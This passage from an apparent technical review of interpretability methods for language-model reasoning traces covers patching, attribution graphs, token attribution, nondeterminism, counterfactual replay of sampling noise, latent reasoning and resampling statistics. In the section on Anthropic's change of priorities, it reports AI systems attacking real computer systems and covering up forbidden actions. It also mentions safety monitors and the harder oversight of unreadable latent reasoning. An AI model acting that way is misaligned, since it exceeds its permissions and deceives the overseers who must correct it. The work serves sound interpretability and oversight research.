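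For each decision, the researchers built pairs of clean and corrupted prompts with the same number of tokens. To study the choice of fact, for example, they replaced one of the facts that the solution uses and updated the list of proven facts to match. This changes the correct token at the decision but not its position. The model processes each prompt with that prompt's solution already written out, so the two passes line up token by token.

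They then patched one attention head at a time. Let Δ be the logit of the clean prompt's token minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's token. A head's sufficiency score is

(Δpatched − Δcorrupted) / (Δclean − Δcorrupted)

where the patched run is the corrupted run with that head's clean activation put in. If Δ is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run, a patch that raises it to 1 scores 0.5. The researchers discarded pairs whose clean and corrupted values differed by less than 0.5, because dividing by a number near zero would have swamped the average. Patching at the token just before a decision identifies heads that make the choice. Patching at the altered facts or rules identifies heads that read them.

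A small set of heads accounts for most of the effect on each decision. In Llama, the top 30 of 1,024 heads for each decision (about 3 percent) restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing facts and rules. Across the models, the same proportion restored roughly 60 to 85 percent for the decision to stop. Corrupting these heads in a clean run largely removed the behaviour. The results held on newly generated puzzles and in two more natural styles of wording. For choosing a rule, one head in Llama accounted for about 30 percent of the effect.

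The heads that read the facts and rules sit in earlier layers, and patching the top-ranked ones usually restored much less. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that several heads carry the same information, so that no small group is essential.

They also switched heads off while the models wrote their own solutions. Setting about 3 percent of heads to zero, drawn from the heads for all three decisions, reduced the accuracy of inference steps to almost zero in every model. Removing random heads did far less damage, even with the same number removed from each layer. On two established logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, the same treatment left phi-4 with 35 and 41 percent accuracy, close to chance. The models still wrote in the right format, but their reasoning was wrong.

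This experiment lets the text change, so it measures fixed-text and through-text effects together, while the patching scores measure only fixed-text effects. Scores on a general-knowledge test also fell, though by less, so the heads are not specific to logic. Some of the damage may come from the method, since setting a head's output to zero can push the rest of the network into states it never normally reaches.

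These puzzles differ considerably from free reasoning. In a template, the researcher knows in advance where each decision falls, which token is correct, and how to write a corrupted prompt of equal length. A researcher studying a "Wait" that follows 50 sentences of failed algebra has none of this information. The models also follow a procedure from the worked examples, so they do not have to devise one. To look for heads that follow the overall search strategy, the researchers changed the order in which the examples explore the rules. The effects were weaker and less consistent across models and templates. Following the search strategy is arguably the part of the task most like choosing an approach to a hard problem.

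### Attribution graphs of single steps

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov et al., 2026) uses less rigid text and tests whether a wrong reasoning step looks different inside the model. Its method, CRV, replaces each MLP in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the MLP using a few active features from a large dictionary. CRV then builds an attribution graph from these features at the last token of each reasoning step. It reduces each graph to statistics, such as the number of active features, their strength and how densely they connect, and a classifier uses these to predict whether the step is wrong.

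The researchers tested CRV on Boolean expressions, arithmetic expressions and GSM8K word problems. They measured its performance with AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 percent. AUROC is the chance that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one.

| Source of steps | Share of steps that are wrong | AUROC of CRV | AUROC of best alternative | Correct steps flagged when catching 95% of errors |
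|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79.2% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37.1% |
| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 79.6% |

The graphs reveal more about errors than the output probabilities or the simple activation-based methods in the comparison, but CRV is still a weak error detector. About 12 of every 1,000 arithmetic steps are wrong, and a threshold that catches 11 of them also flags about 370 correct steps. The GSM8K labels are also uncertain because another language model assigned them. That model agreed with human annotators on 84 percent of a sample of Boolean and arithmetic steps.

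The signs of error also vary with the task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on GSM8K, below the best alternative. Training on all three kinds of problem raised the GSM8K score to 70.6. One classifier can therefore learn several patterns, but it needs training examples of each.

The graph's position in the text matters. At the last token of a step, the context already contains the whole step, including any mistake, and the graph explains the model's prediction of what follows. When Zhao and colleagues built the graph at the end of the previous step instead, AUROC fell from 92.5 to 86.0 on arithmetic but barely changed on GSM8K. They argue that the traces of a faulty calculation are most complete once the step is finished. But part of the arithmetic signal could also be the model's response to an error already in its context. A graph at the token where the wrong number first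 appeared would help separate these explanations.

The researchers got more direct evidence by changing the model's activations. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph showed a very active feature in the last layer that is associated with multiplication. When the researchers set this feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and went on to the correct answer, 147. A graph computed on fixed text had led them to an intervention with a large effect through the text the model wrote next. They also fixed another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. They call the work a proof of concept, and two hand-picked cases do not show how often such a repair succeeds.

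### What the graphs cost

Zhao and colleagues describe CRV as too computationally intensive for practical use as a verifier. They trained the transcoders on 10 billion tokens, using 32 Nvidia H200 processors. Each layer's transcoder has 131,072 features and keeps 128 of them active at each token. Over 32 layers, that makes 4,096 active features per token, which is also the maximum number of features their software keeps in a whole graph. A step with 200 tokens before it has more than 800,000 active features, so the graph can include at most half a percent of them. An average trace in *Thought Anchors* would have about 17 million active features. Zhao and colleagues also avoided reasoning models because search and backtracking would make single steps harder to study.

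Circuit analysis runs out of memory before the traces get very long. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran CRV on four question sets using one processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and it ran out of memory on two of them, one on logic and one on biomedicine.

Their own method, CIE-Scorer, reduces the cost by choosing tokens before tracing anything. Within each sentence, it first discards tokens that the model was nearly certain about. It then replaces each remaining candidate with an alternative and lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence. A candidate scores highly if the new sentence has a different meaning and if the model's predictions after it change. The final ranking multiplies this score by a bonus for uncertainty:

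importance = necessity × (1 + β · entropy)

Here entropy measures how widely the model spread its probability over possible tokens, and β sets how much weight entropy gets. The method keeps the top few tokens that do not duplicate one another, starts the trace at the last of them, and includes only features at the chosen tokens.

The replacement test is needed because uncertainty alone is a poor guide. The model may be uncertain which of two connecting words to use even when either would lead to the same reasoning. On questions about common misconceptions, the full method reached 78 percent accuracy, compared with 70 percent when selecting by entropy alone and 68 percent when selecting by replacement alone. The replacement test also provides a limited measurement of a through-text effect, since it stops just after the sentence and does not follow the change to the final answer.

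Shen and colleagues report that their method uses 48 to 55 percent less peak memory than CRV and traces 62 to 69 percent fewer tokens. On the two question sets that CRV could handle, running time fell by 47 and 68 percent. These savings are useful, but even if memory grew only in proportion to length, halving it would only double the longest trace that fits. Accuracy at detecting unfaithful reasoning is harder to interpret. A high score shows agreement with human annotators, who looked for observable signs of unfaithfulness and had no independent record of what the model computed.

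### Passing credit back through the reasoning

Token attribution takes less compute than circuit analysis because it only identifies which tokens in the context an output depends on, without trying to identify features or circuits. When applied to a reasoning model, however, the standard methods unhelpfully attribute the output to the sentence just before it.

In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this with Qwen3-8B on a task that requires finding several facts in a long text. As the reasoning got longer, its share of the credit for the answer rose from about 80 to over 90 percent. When the model answered directly, 26 percent of the facts it needed were among the top tenth of input tokens by credit, but this fell below 10 percent when it reasoned first, even though the ranking excluded the reasoning tokens.

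One remedy is to trace the credit back in stages. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, build a graph that links each generated piece of text to the prompt and to everything generated before it. The weights on the links into each piece sum to 1, so multiplying the weights along a path gives the share of credit assigned through that path. If 90 percent of an answer's credit goes to one sentence, and 70 percent of that sentence's credit goes to one fact in the prompt, the fact receives 63 percent of the answer's credit through this path. Adding up all the paths from the fact to the answer gives the fact's total.

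Doing this token by token is slow because each reasoning token needs its own attribution run. Pan and colleagues report that attribution for a chain of a few hundred tokens takes hours on one processor. Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path as IPG does, can take more than 10 hours to explain a 5,000-token output.

Their alternative, FlashTrace, treats a whole span of tokens as a single target. In an attention head, a source token contributes the same vector to every token that attends to it, and only the attention weight differs. FlashTrace therefore adds up the weights first and computes each vector once. For a span of M tokens in a context of N, this reduces the computation from the order of M × N to the order of N. The method first targets the answer, then repeats the calculation with the reasoning tokens as the target, weighted by their scores. Even one such repetition,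 called a hop, improves the results. Pan and colleagues report a speedup of more than 130 times over earlier methods, and FlashTrace remains practical at 10,000 tokens.

FlashTrace scores a contribution by how much the receiving vector would shrink without it. It sets negative scores to zero, so it cannot show that a token made the answer less likely. The scores measure how much information flows from one token to another, which is not the same as a causal effect.

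Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, start from a measured causal difference instead. They take a stored response y, including its reasoning, and add up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

F(x; y) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, earlier tokens of y)

DeltaTrace computes F twice, once with the original prompt x and once with the prompt tokens of interest replaced by end-of-text markers. It then divides the difference between the two values among those tokens. Each token's share can be positive or negative, and the shares sum exactly to the difference.

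Ordinary gradients cannot do this, because they describe only very small changes. Suppose an attention weight rises from 0.2 in the masked run to 0.6 in the original run, while the value it multiplies rises from 1 to 3. The product rises from 0.2 to 1.8, a change of 1.6. Gradients at the original run predict a change of 0.4 × 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.4. DeltaTrace multiplies each factor's change by the other factor's average over the two runs, which gives 0.4 × 2 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.6, so each factor gets half the credit. It applies similar rules to every operation in the network, using two forward passes followed by one backward pass.

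Attribution still passes through the reasoning, because the model's internal representations of the reasoning tokens differ between the two runs. The tokens themselves receive no attribution because they are identical in both runs.

On 16 examples with Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace typically took 11.4 seconds and 18.8 gigabytes of memory in total, compared with 12.2 seconds and 21.5 gigabytes for FlashTrace with one hop. Extra memory grows in proportion to length, but the arithmetic in attention still grows with the square of length. In tasks that follow a chain of variable assignments, DeltaTrace found 88 percent of the relevant tokens and FlashTrace found 77 percent. Both did badly when the prompt asked for eight separate items. Within the allowed tenth of the input, DeltaTrace found 14 percent and FlashTrace found 8 percent.

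Liang and colleagues also mask the highest-ranked tokens step by step and check how quickly the probability of the stored response falls. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks by the simpler of their two measures. This test holds the response fixed too, so it shows how well a method finds the tokens that affect that response's probability, but not what the model would have written without them.

The measured difference contains part of the through-text effect. F is the log-probability of the entire response, so a difference of 3 means that the original prompt made this exact text about 20 times as likely as the masked prompt did. But the difference doesn't capture what the model would have written from the masked prompt. If it would have reasoned differently and reached the same answer, the masked tokens hardly affected the outcome, even if they strongly affected the wording. *DeltaTrace*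 notes in an appendix that comparing a choice with alternatives sampled from the model, and averaging the difference in final reward, gives the quantity that policy gradients use. The paper leaves this for future work.

### A change of priorities at Anthropic

The Anthropic team that published the circuit-tracing method behind these graphs has changed direction. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

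This is partly because a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but Lindsey also describes growing demand for quicker answers. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading the trace may reveal less than it used to. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators then need to know what drove a particular decision, which may not require a full map of the network. The team has found it easier to translate internal activity into text, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough for a primary line of defence.

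## Does the problem go away if the randomness is removed?

Teacher forcing avoids randomness by fixing a trace that the model has already written, so it cannot show how an intervention would have changed the text. Researchers could instead let the model write but remove the randomness, most simply by always choosing the most likely token. They could also record the random numbers used to generate a trace and reuse them after an intervention. A more drastic option is to study models that pass vectors from step to step and write no words until the answer.

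### Always choosing the likeliest token

At temperature zero, the software picks the token with the largest logit at every step, which is called greedy decoding. In principle, each prompt then produces exactly one trace, so a researcher can compare a patched run directly with an unpatched one.

The choice of token still changes abruptly, however, and there are no longer many draws whose average changes smoothly. This can badly distort how important a component appears. In the earlier choice between two tokens, rollouts from A succeed 90 percent of the time and rollouts from B 30 percent. Suppose a component raises A's probability from 10 to 45 percent. Under ordinary sampling, the success rate rises from 36 to 57 percent, but greedy decoding picks B either way, so the component appears to have no effect. A component that raises A's probability from 49 to 51 percent adds only 1.2 points to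 the success rate under sampling. Under greedy decoding, it switches the choice from B to A, and it will look decisive if the two resulting traces end in different answers.

The greedy trace may also be atypical. *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy* (2024) reports that greedy answers are usually slightly shorter than sampled ones, and that one small model, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, did much better with greedy decoding on school word problems. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) instead cites evidence that models perform worse when forced to choose tokens deterministically. Whether greedy decoding helps or hurts probably depends on the model and the task. Either way, an explanation of the greedy trace may not apply to the traces that the model writes in normal use.

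### Greedy runs that still differ

Even greedy decoding is often not repeatable, because computers round numbers. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. The order of additions inside a forward pass can therefore change the logits slightly, especially in BF16, a common 16-bit format that stores only 7 binary digits after the leading 1, compared with 23 in the 32-bit format FP32.

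Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured the consequences for four models. They ran greedy decoding on 12 set-ups that differed in processor type, processor count and batch size (the number of requests handled together). The table gives the standard deviation across set-ups on AIME 2024 for a reasoning model and an ordinary one.

| Model | Number format | Spread in accuracy (points) | Spread in length (tokens) |
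|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | FP16 | 5.74 | 5,990 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | FP32 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | BF16 | 1.71 | 211 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FP16 | 0 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FP32 | 0 | 0 |

On AIME's 30 problems, 9.15 points is a little under three problems. The effect on the text is clearer. On MATH-500, more than 90 percent of the reasoning model's answers diverged at some point across the set-ups in BF16, compared with 2.2 percent in FP32. Answers diverge when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example, "know" led "have" by 49.75 to 43.91 percent on one set-up, while on another "have" led by 46.65 to 46.64. Reasoning models often have small gaps in probability between the top two tokens, and because their traces are long, a single flip can change a lot of the text that follows.

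Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of additions to the scheduling of parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* disputes this, because repeating the same matrix multiplication on the same data gives identical results. It attributes the change to batch size instead, which on a shared server depends on how many people are using the model. The lab asked a large Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

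After the lab rewrote the relevant operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller average slowdown of about 34 percent. LMSYS's software also accepts a random seed for each request, which makes sampled traces repeatable too. Yuan and colleagues instead store the weights in 16 bits but calculate in 32, which kept divergence below 3.4 percent and used 34 percent less memory than full FP32.

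Runs can therefore be made repeatable with moderate overhead, but the traces remain sensitive to small changes. If rounding can redirect most greedy traces, so can a patch that changes the logits just as little. A changed trace is then weak evidence that the patched component matters for the reasoning. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues more broadly against deterministic inference, and cites tests in which accuracy at temperature zero varied by double-digit percentages between runs. For evaluation, Yuan and colleagues recommend sampling many runs and reporting averages with error bars if there is enough compute, and using FP32 if there is only a single greedy run.

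### Replaying the same luck

Recording the noise does not change the model's behaviour, because each trace is still an ordinary sample. The prompt, the network and the recorded noise together determine the whole trace if the software samples with the Gumbel-max trick.

Chatzi and colleagues treat sampling as a causal model in which each choice has two inputs, the probabilities from the network and noise from outside it. A researcher can change a word or an activation, keep the same noise, and find out what the original trace would have become, which the theory of causation calls a counterfactual. An ordinary intervention draws new noise, so it shows how the altered model behaves in general but not what would have happened in the original run.

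In their example, A has a probability of 0.6 and B has 0.4, and the sampler draws A. An intervention then raises A to 0.7. A fresh draw would still produce B 30 percent of the time, although the intervention favoured A. If the sampler reuses the old noise, it must draw A again, because A already had the larger total and its lead has grown. Under this property, called counterfactual stability, the drawn token changes only if another token's probability has risen relative to its own. If the intervention had instead lowered A to 0.5, the sampler would have drawn A again with the old noise in five cases out of six.

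Replay can make comparisons much less noisy. Over many runs of this example, tokens drawn independently before and after the intervention differ 46 percent of the time. With shared noise, they differ 10 percent of the time, and every difference is a switch from B to A caused by the intervention.

Storing a random number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so Chatzi and colleagues save the state of the random number generator at each step and recreate the noise when they need it. They tested the method on Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct by replacing one random token in an answer and regenerating everything after it. Across 2,000 prompts, the new text was closer to the original with recreated noise than with fresh noise.

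The texts still drifted apart when the noise was replayed. In one story, a Captain Lyra finds a legendary island, reaches for its treasure and ends up with nothing. The researchers changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest with the same noise. The next sentence stayed the same, but on the island Maeve wishes for her lost love, who returns, and the story ends happily. The prompt had asked for either a happy or a sad ending, and changing the name was enough to switch between them. Changing the ship's name or removing the word "trusty" also altered the story. These are anecdotes, but they show that fresh noise is not the only reason traces diverge. A small change in the probabilities can change which token is chosen, and that token then changes the probabilities of everything after it.

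### Recovering noise that nobody recorded

For most existing texts, nobody saved the noise. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, infer it from the text. Write ℓᵥ for the logit of token v, uᵥ for its noise and yᵥ = ℓᵥ + uᵥ for its total. The observed token w must have had the largest total. At each position, the algorithm takes three steps:

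1. Draw the winning total y_w from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σᵥ exp(ℓᵥ), which is the distribution of the largest total.
2. Draw a total for every other token from its own shifted Gumbel distribution, cut off so that it cannot exceed y_w.
3. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.

Many sets of noise values could have produced the same text. The algorithm draws one of them at random, in proportion to how likely each is, so running it repeatedly gives a range of counterfactuals for the same text.

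Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of changes to a model. They applied MEMIT, a method for editing single facts, to GPT2-XL, an early language model, to change the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. They also tested edits to where koalas live, steering of internal activations, and instruction tuning. The original models continued the first five words of 500 Wikipedia sentences by up to 25 tokens. These sentences were mostly unrelated to the edits, so a precise edit should have left the continuations unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise method, but its counterfactuals still typically differed from the originals by 10 to 15 percent in edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other.

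On 75 sentences that placed the Louvre in Paris, the edit often failed. With the noise replayed, the museum moved to Rome in 54.6 percent of the counterfactuals and stayed in Paris in 45.4 percent. Other details also changed, such as in one sentence where the Louvre's founding date went from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

This method is attractive for interpretability because it measures the effect an intervention has by changing the text, which patching a fixed trace misses. A researcher could switch off an attention head and see which words of a particular trace would have been different. But edit distance is a crude measure here, because it counts a harmless change of wording as much as a changed conclusion.

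### Where replay breaks down

The counterfactual depends on how the sampler uses its noise, and many different samplers produce the same probabilities. Suppose the next token is "So" with a probability of 40 percent, "Wait" with 30 percent or "Then" with 30 percent. A sampler could lay these probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick a random point, instead of using Gumbel noise. The point 0.65 falls in the section for "Wait", which runs from 0.4 to 0.7. If an intervention changes the probabilities to 20, 40 and 40 percent, "Wait" runs from 0.2 to 0.6 and the same point gives "Then", even though "Wait" has become more likely and is still as likely as "Then". A Gumbel sampler that had picked "Wait" before the intervention would have kept it.

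No amount of data on the model's outputs can show which answer is right, because any given token is as likely under one sampler as under the other. Ravfogel and colleagues defend the Gumbel version because it is simple and has long been used in research on human choices. Chatzi and colleagues find stability appealing but accept that whether it is appropriate depends on the application. A researcher who runs the model knows which sampler the software used, but the counterfactual then depends partly on the software. The average success rate after an intervention is unambiguous because it is the same for every correct sampler.

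A more practical problem is that these methods attach noise to positions in the text. If an intervention adds one token, every later token shifts one position later and is chosen with the noise originally used for the token after it. Noise at different positions is independent, so replaying it then works no better than drawing fresh noise, though many tokens are nearly certain and would probably be the same either way. The algorithm in *Gumbel Machine* also matches noise by position, and it has to draw new noise once the new text becomes longer than the original. In a reasoning trace, an intervention that triggers five extra sentences of checking would misalign the noise for everything after them.

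Even when the noise is perfectly aligned, replaying it can preserve a token but change what the choice means. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a player meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. In the counterfactual, the player meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replaying the noise makes the player more likely to pick 2 again, even though that choice is now reckless instead of cautious. The paper's method first sorts actions by meaning, such as cautious or courageous, and carries over the meaning instead of the token. It kept the meaning more consistent than token-level replay in tests on a text game, short biographies and Reddit comments. But a person or another language model has to choose the categories, and it is not obvious which ones would suit a long piece of mathematical reasoning.

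### Reasoning in vectors

Some experimental models don't sample while reasoning. In latent reasoning, the network's final vector at one position becomes the input at the next, sometimes after a small transformation, without being converted to a word in between. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes this process as deterministic. The process is also differentiable, so gradients can pass from the answer back through every reasoning step. These models therefore offer a partial test of how much of the difficulty comes from sampling.

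In *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*, Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues studied a version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, trained with a method called CODI. This method teaches the model to reason either in words or in six latent vectors, and trains its internal state just before the answer to be similar in both modes. On GSM8K word problems, latent reasoning raised accuracy slightly, from 36.7 percent when the model answered directly to 41.6 percent, while written reasoning raised it to 42.1 percent.

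The researchers then wrote 20 templates for three-step problems. In one, a team of 3 recruits 5 people, and each member then recruits 2 more. The steps are 3 + 5 = 8, 8 × 2 = 16 and 8 + 16 = 24. They read the vectors with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion from vectors to word scores at earlier points in the network. The first intermediate value, 8, appeared at the third vector, and the second, 16, at the fifth.

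Patching showed that the model uses these values. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems that shared the same intermediate value left accuracy unchanged, while an average from problems with different values lowered it. Inserting a different second value at the fifth vector led the model to give the answer that fitted the new value far more often than inserting a random vector did, but still not in most cases, perhaps because the prompt still pointed to the original answer.

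To test how much the latent vectors could do alone, the researchers obscured the numbers in the prompt by averaging its activations over 50 versions of each problem. Accuracy fell from 55 percent to almost nothing. Restoring the original latent vectors raised it to about 20 percent, and so did using vectors from other problems with the same intermediate values. The vectors therefore seem to contribute mostly the intermediate values, but the model also relies heavily on the prompt.

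### Readable vectors and used vectors

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tested more models and tasks, using CODI and Coconut, a method that gradually replaces written steps with latent vectors during training, on both GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost never needed the vectors and usually gave the same answer when the researchers skipped the latent reasoning entirely. Models that reasoned in words needed 47 to 98 percent of their reasoning. The latent models' good results on these puzzles seem to come from their training, because models trained on the same data did about as well when they answered directly.

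The vectors did matter for arithmetic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into its ten most likely tokens and searched them for the steps of a known correct solution. When they also allowed numbers from the question as inputs to a step, they found a complete solution in 65 to 93 percent of the problems that the models answered correctly, depending on the model. They found solutions to unrelated problems at most 8 percent of the time. Without numbers from the question, the rate of complete solutions fell to between 8 and 17 percent for three of the four models, because their vectors mostly held the results of steps and not the inputs.

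Dilgren and Wiegreffe also looked for solutions without knowing the right one. For each possible step, they changed a number in the question and checked whether the decoded result changed as that step predicted. In Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they found a full solution for 93 percent of correct answers when each step had to pass one of three such checks, 84 percent when it had to pass two, and 67 percent when it had to pass all three. The success rate was much lower for wrong answers. They stress that these solutions are plausible hypotheses, and that finding one does not prove the model used it.

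Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained a control model whose latent positions held fixed, learned tokens, so that no vector passed from one step to the next. Intermediate results were easier to decode from this control than from CODI, but the control solved only 26 percent of the arithmetic problems, while CODI solved 42 percent. Intermediate results that look like signs of a step-by-step calculation can therefore appear in a model that passes no vector between steps.

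Removing the vectors is more informative, but the effect varies by task and model. Without them, Coconut's accuracy fell from 35.7 to 7.7 percent on arithmetic but only from 98.0 to 97.8 percent on a logic task. In a Coconut model trained with its lessons partly out of order, removing the vectors raised arithmetic accuracy from 30.8 to 39.1 percent. Patching showed that the vectors strongly influenced that model's answers, so in this case their influence made the answers worse.

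### What remains without sampling

These experiments suggest that sampling makes causal tests require much more compute. In a latent model, one patched run gives the effect on that problem, so researchers don't need to average over hundreds of rollouts. Cywinski and colleagues found their two intermediate values in a short research sprint. But their model used six vectors instead of thousands of tokens, and the templates fixed the number of steps in advance, so the comparison does not separate the effect of sampling from the effects of length and difficulty.

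Several other problems clearly do not come from sampling, since they also appear in models without it. A model can reach the same answer by another route from the prompt, and a value can be readable in the model even if the model does not use it. The steps also do not form a simple chain. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) intervened on one latent step at a time and found that different steps have different functions and that their influence often skips neighbouring steps.

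Giving up text also makes oversight much harder, because nobody can read the trace. The decoding results are somewhat reassuring, but CODI and Coconut were both trained on written solutions, which may have kept their vectors close to words. Cywinski and colleagues warn that a model trained purely by reinforcement learning, without written examples to imitate, might develop representations that cannot be decoded with the logit lens.

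A deterministic latent trace also has only one possible next vector at each point, so a researcher who wants to know what difference that vector made has to replace it with a vector from another problem, an average vector or random numbers. In a written trace, the researcher can get other plausible next sentences by sampling again from the model's own probabilities.

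## How many resampled continuations does it take to see past the noise?

Resampling has become the main response to randomness. Researchers cut a trace at some point, keep the text before the cut, and let the model write many new continuations, called rollouts, each with its own final answer. Macar and colleagues argue that a single trace cannot support causal claims. Nobody can map the whole distribution of traces that a model could have written, but researchers can use resampling to measure a manageable part of it, which is how often each answer follows the text up to a chosen point.

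### The outcome distribution

The outcome distribution at a point in a trace consists of the shares of rollouts from there that end in each possible answer. Write oₜ for this distribution just before token t, and oₜ(w) for the distribution once the model has written token w in that position. Then

oₜ = Σ p(w | text so far) · oₜ(w)

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w. Suppose the model will write "Wait" with a probability of 16 percent and "So" with 84 percent. If 80 percent of rollouts from "Wait" reach the right answer, compared with 50 percent from "So", the right answer has a share of about 55 percent before the choice. Sampling "Wait" raises it by 25 points, and sampling "So" lowers it by 5. Weighted by their probabilities, these changes cancel out. This always holds, so a model that is almost certain of its answer can rarely meet a token that overturns it.

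A forking point is a token or sentence at which the outcome distribution changes sharply. To find one, researchers have to estimate the distribution at many positions and decide which differences are real.

### Forking Paths Analysis

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, introduced a systematic way to do this, called Forking Paths Analysis:

1. The model writes one answer by greedy decoding, which becomes the base path. The researchers record the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at every position.
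2. At each position, they take up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 percent. They attach each one to the preceding text and sample 30 continuations from it.
3. A second language model extracts the final answer from each continuation, and the researchers combine the answers into outcome distributions.

They applied the method to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on seven tasks with about 30 questions each. It is not a reasoning model in the current sense, but they prompted it to think step by step on six of the tasks.

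The automatic search for forks first reduced each outcome distribution to one number, its distance from the distribution at the start. A statistical model then divided the resulting series into segments, fitted a straight line to each, and estimated the probability of a break at every token. It found at least one break in 63 percent of answers on a task of joining the last letters of names, and in 27 to 43 percent on mathematics and knowledge questions. It found breaks in 7 percent of short stories and in none of the answers to an easy coin-flipping puzzle.

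Some forks are easy to understand. In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most common outcome until the model wrote "Mia", after which nearly every rollout ended in Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. Other forks are more surprising. In a word problem, the most common answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both were wrong, although the correct answer had been the most likely one at the start.

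A token's probability is a poor guide to where forks occur. Bigelow and colleagues found almost no relationship between a token's probability and the chance that it marked a fork, and many of the clearest forks occurred at tokens the model was likely to write. Uncertainty about the next token can be a poor guide too. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a trace from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, resampled 16 times at each of 128 line breaks. Six of the ten positions where the model was most uncertain about the next token came late in the trace, when every rollout already gave the right answer and the model was uncertain only about wording.

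The break detector misses forks that the base path did not take. To include them, Bigelow and colleagues added up the probabilities of alternative tokens that would have greatly changed the outcome distribution (equivalent to at least 42 percentage points when there are two possible answers). The average chance of finishing an answer without sampling any such token ranged from 13 to 33 percent, depending on the task. This calculation assumes that a run returns to the base path after sampling any other alternative token. Real runs soon leave the base path, so these percentages don't measure how often they change course.

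### The error in each estimate

If a share p of all possible rollouts from a position end in the right answer, an estimate from S independent rollouts has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/S)

With 100 rollouts and a true share of 50 percent, the standard error is 5 percentage points. The difference between two positions combines two such errors, so its standard error is about 7 points. The table gives these figures for other numbers of rollouts. The last column shows the smallest change that a standard test at the 5 percent level would detect 80 percent of the time.

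| Rollouts per position | Error of one share (points) | Error of a difference (points) | Detectable change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 | 12.9 | 36 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 10.0 | 28 |
| 100 | 5.0 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 200 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 14 |
| 392 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 6 |

These are worst-case figures, because the error is largest at a share of 50 percent. At a share of 10 percent, 50 rollouts are enough to detect a change of about 17 points.

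Testing many positions produces more false positives. If a researcher tests each of the 144 sentences in an average *Thought Anchors* trace at the 5 percent level and none has an effect, about seven will still appear significant. These false positives may also look convincing on a graph, because one unrepresentative batch of rollouts produces an apparent jump at one sentence and a reversal at the next.

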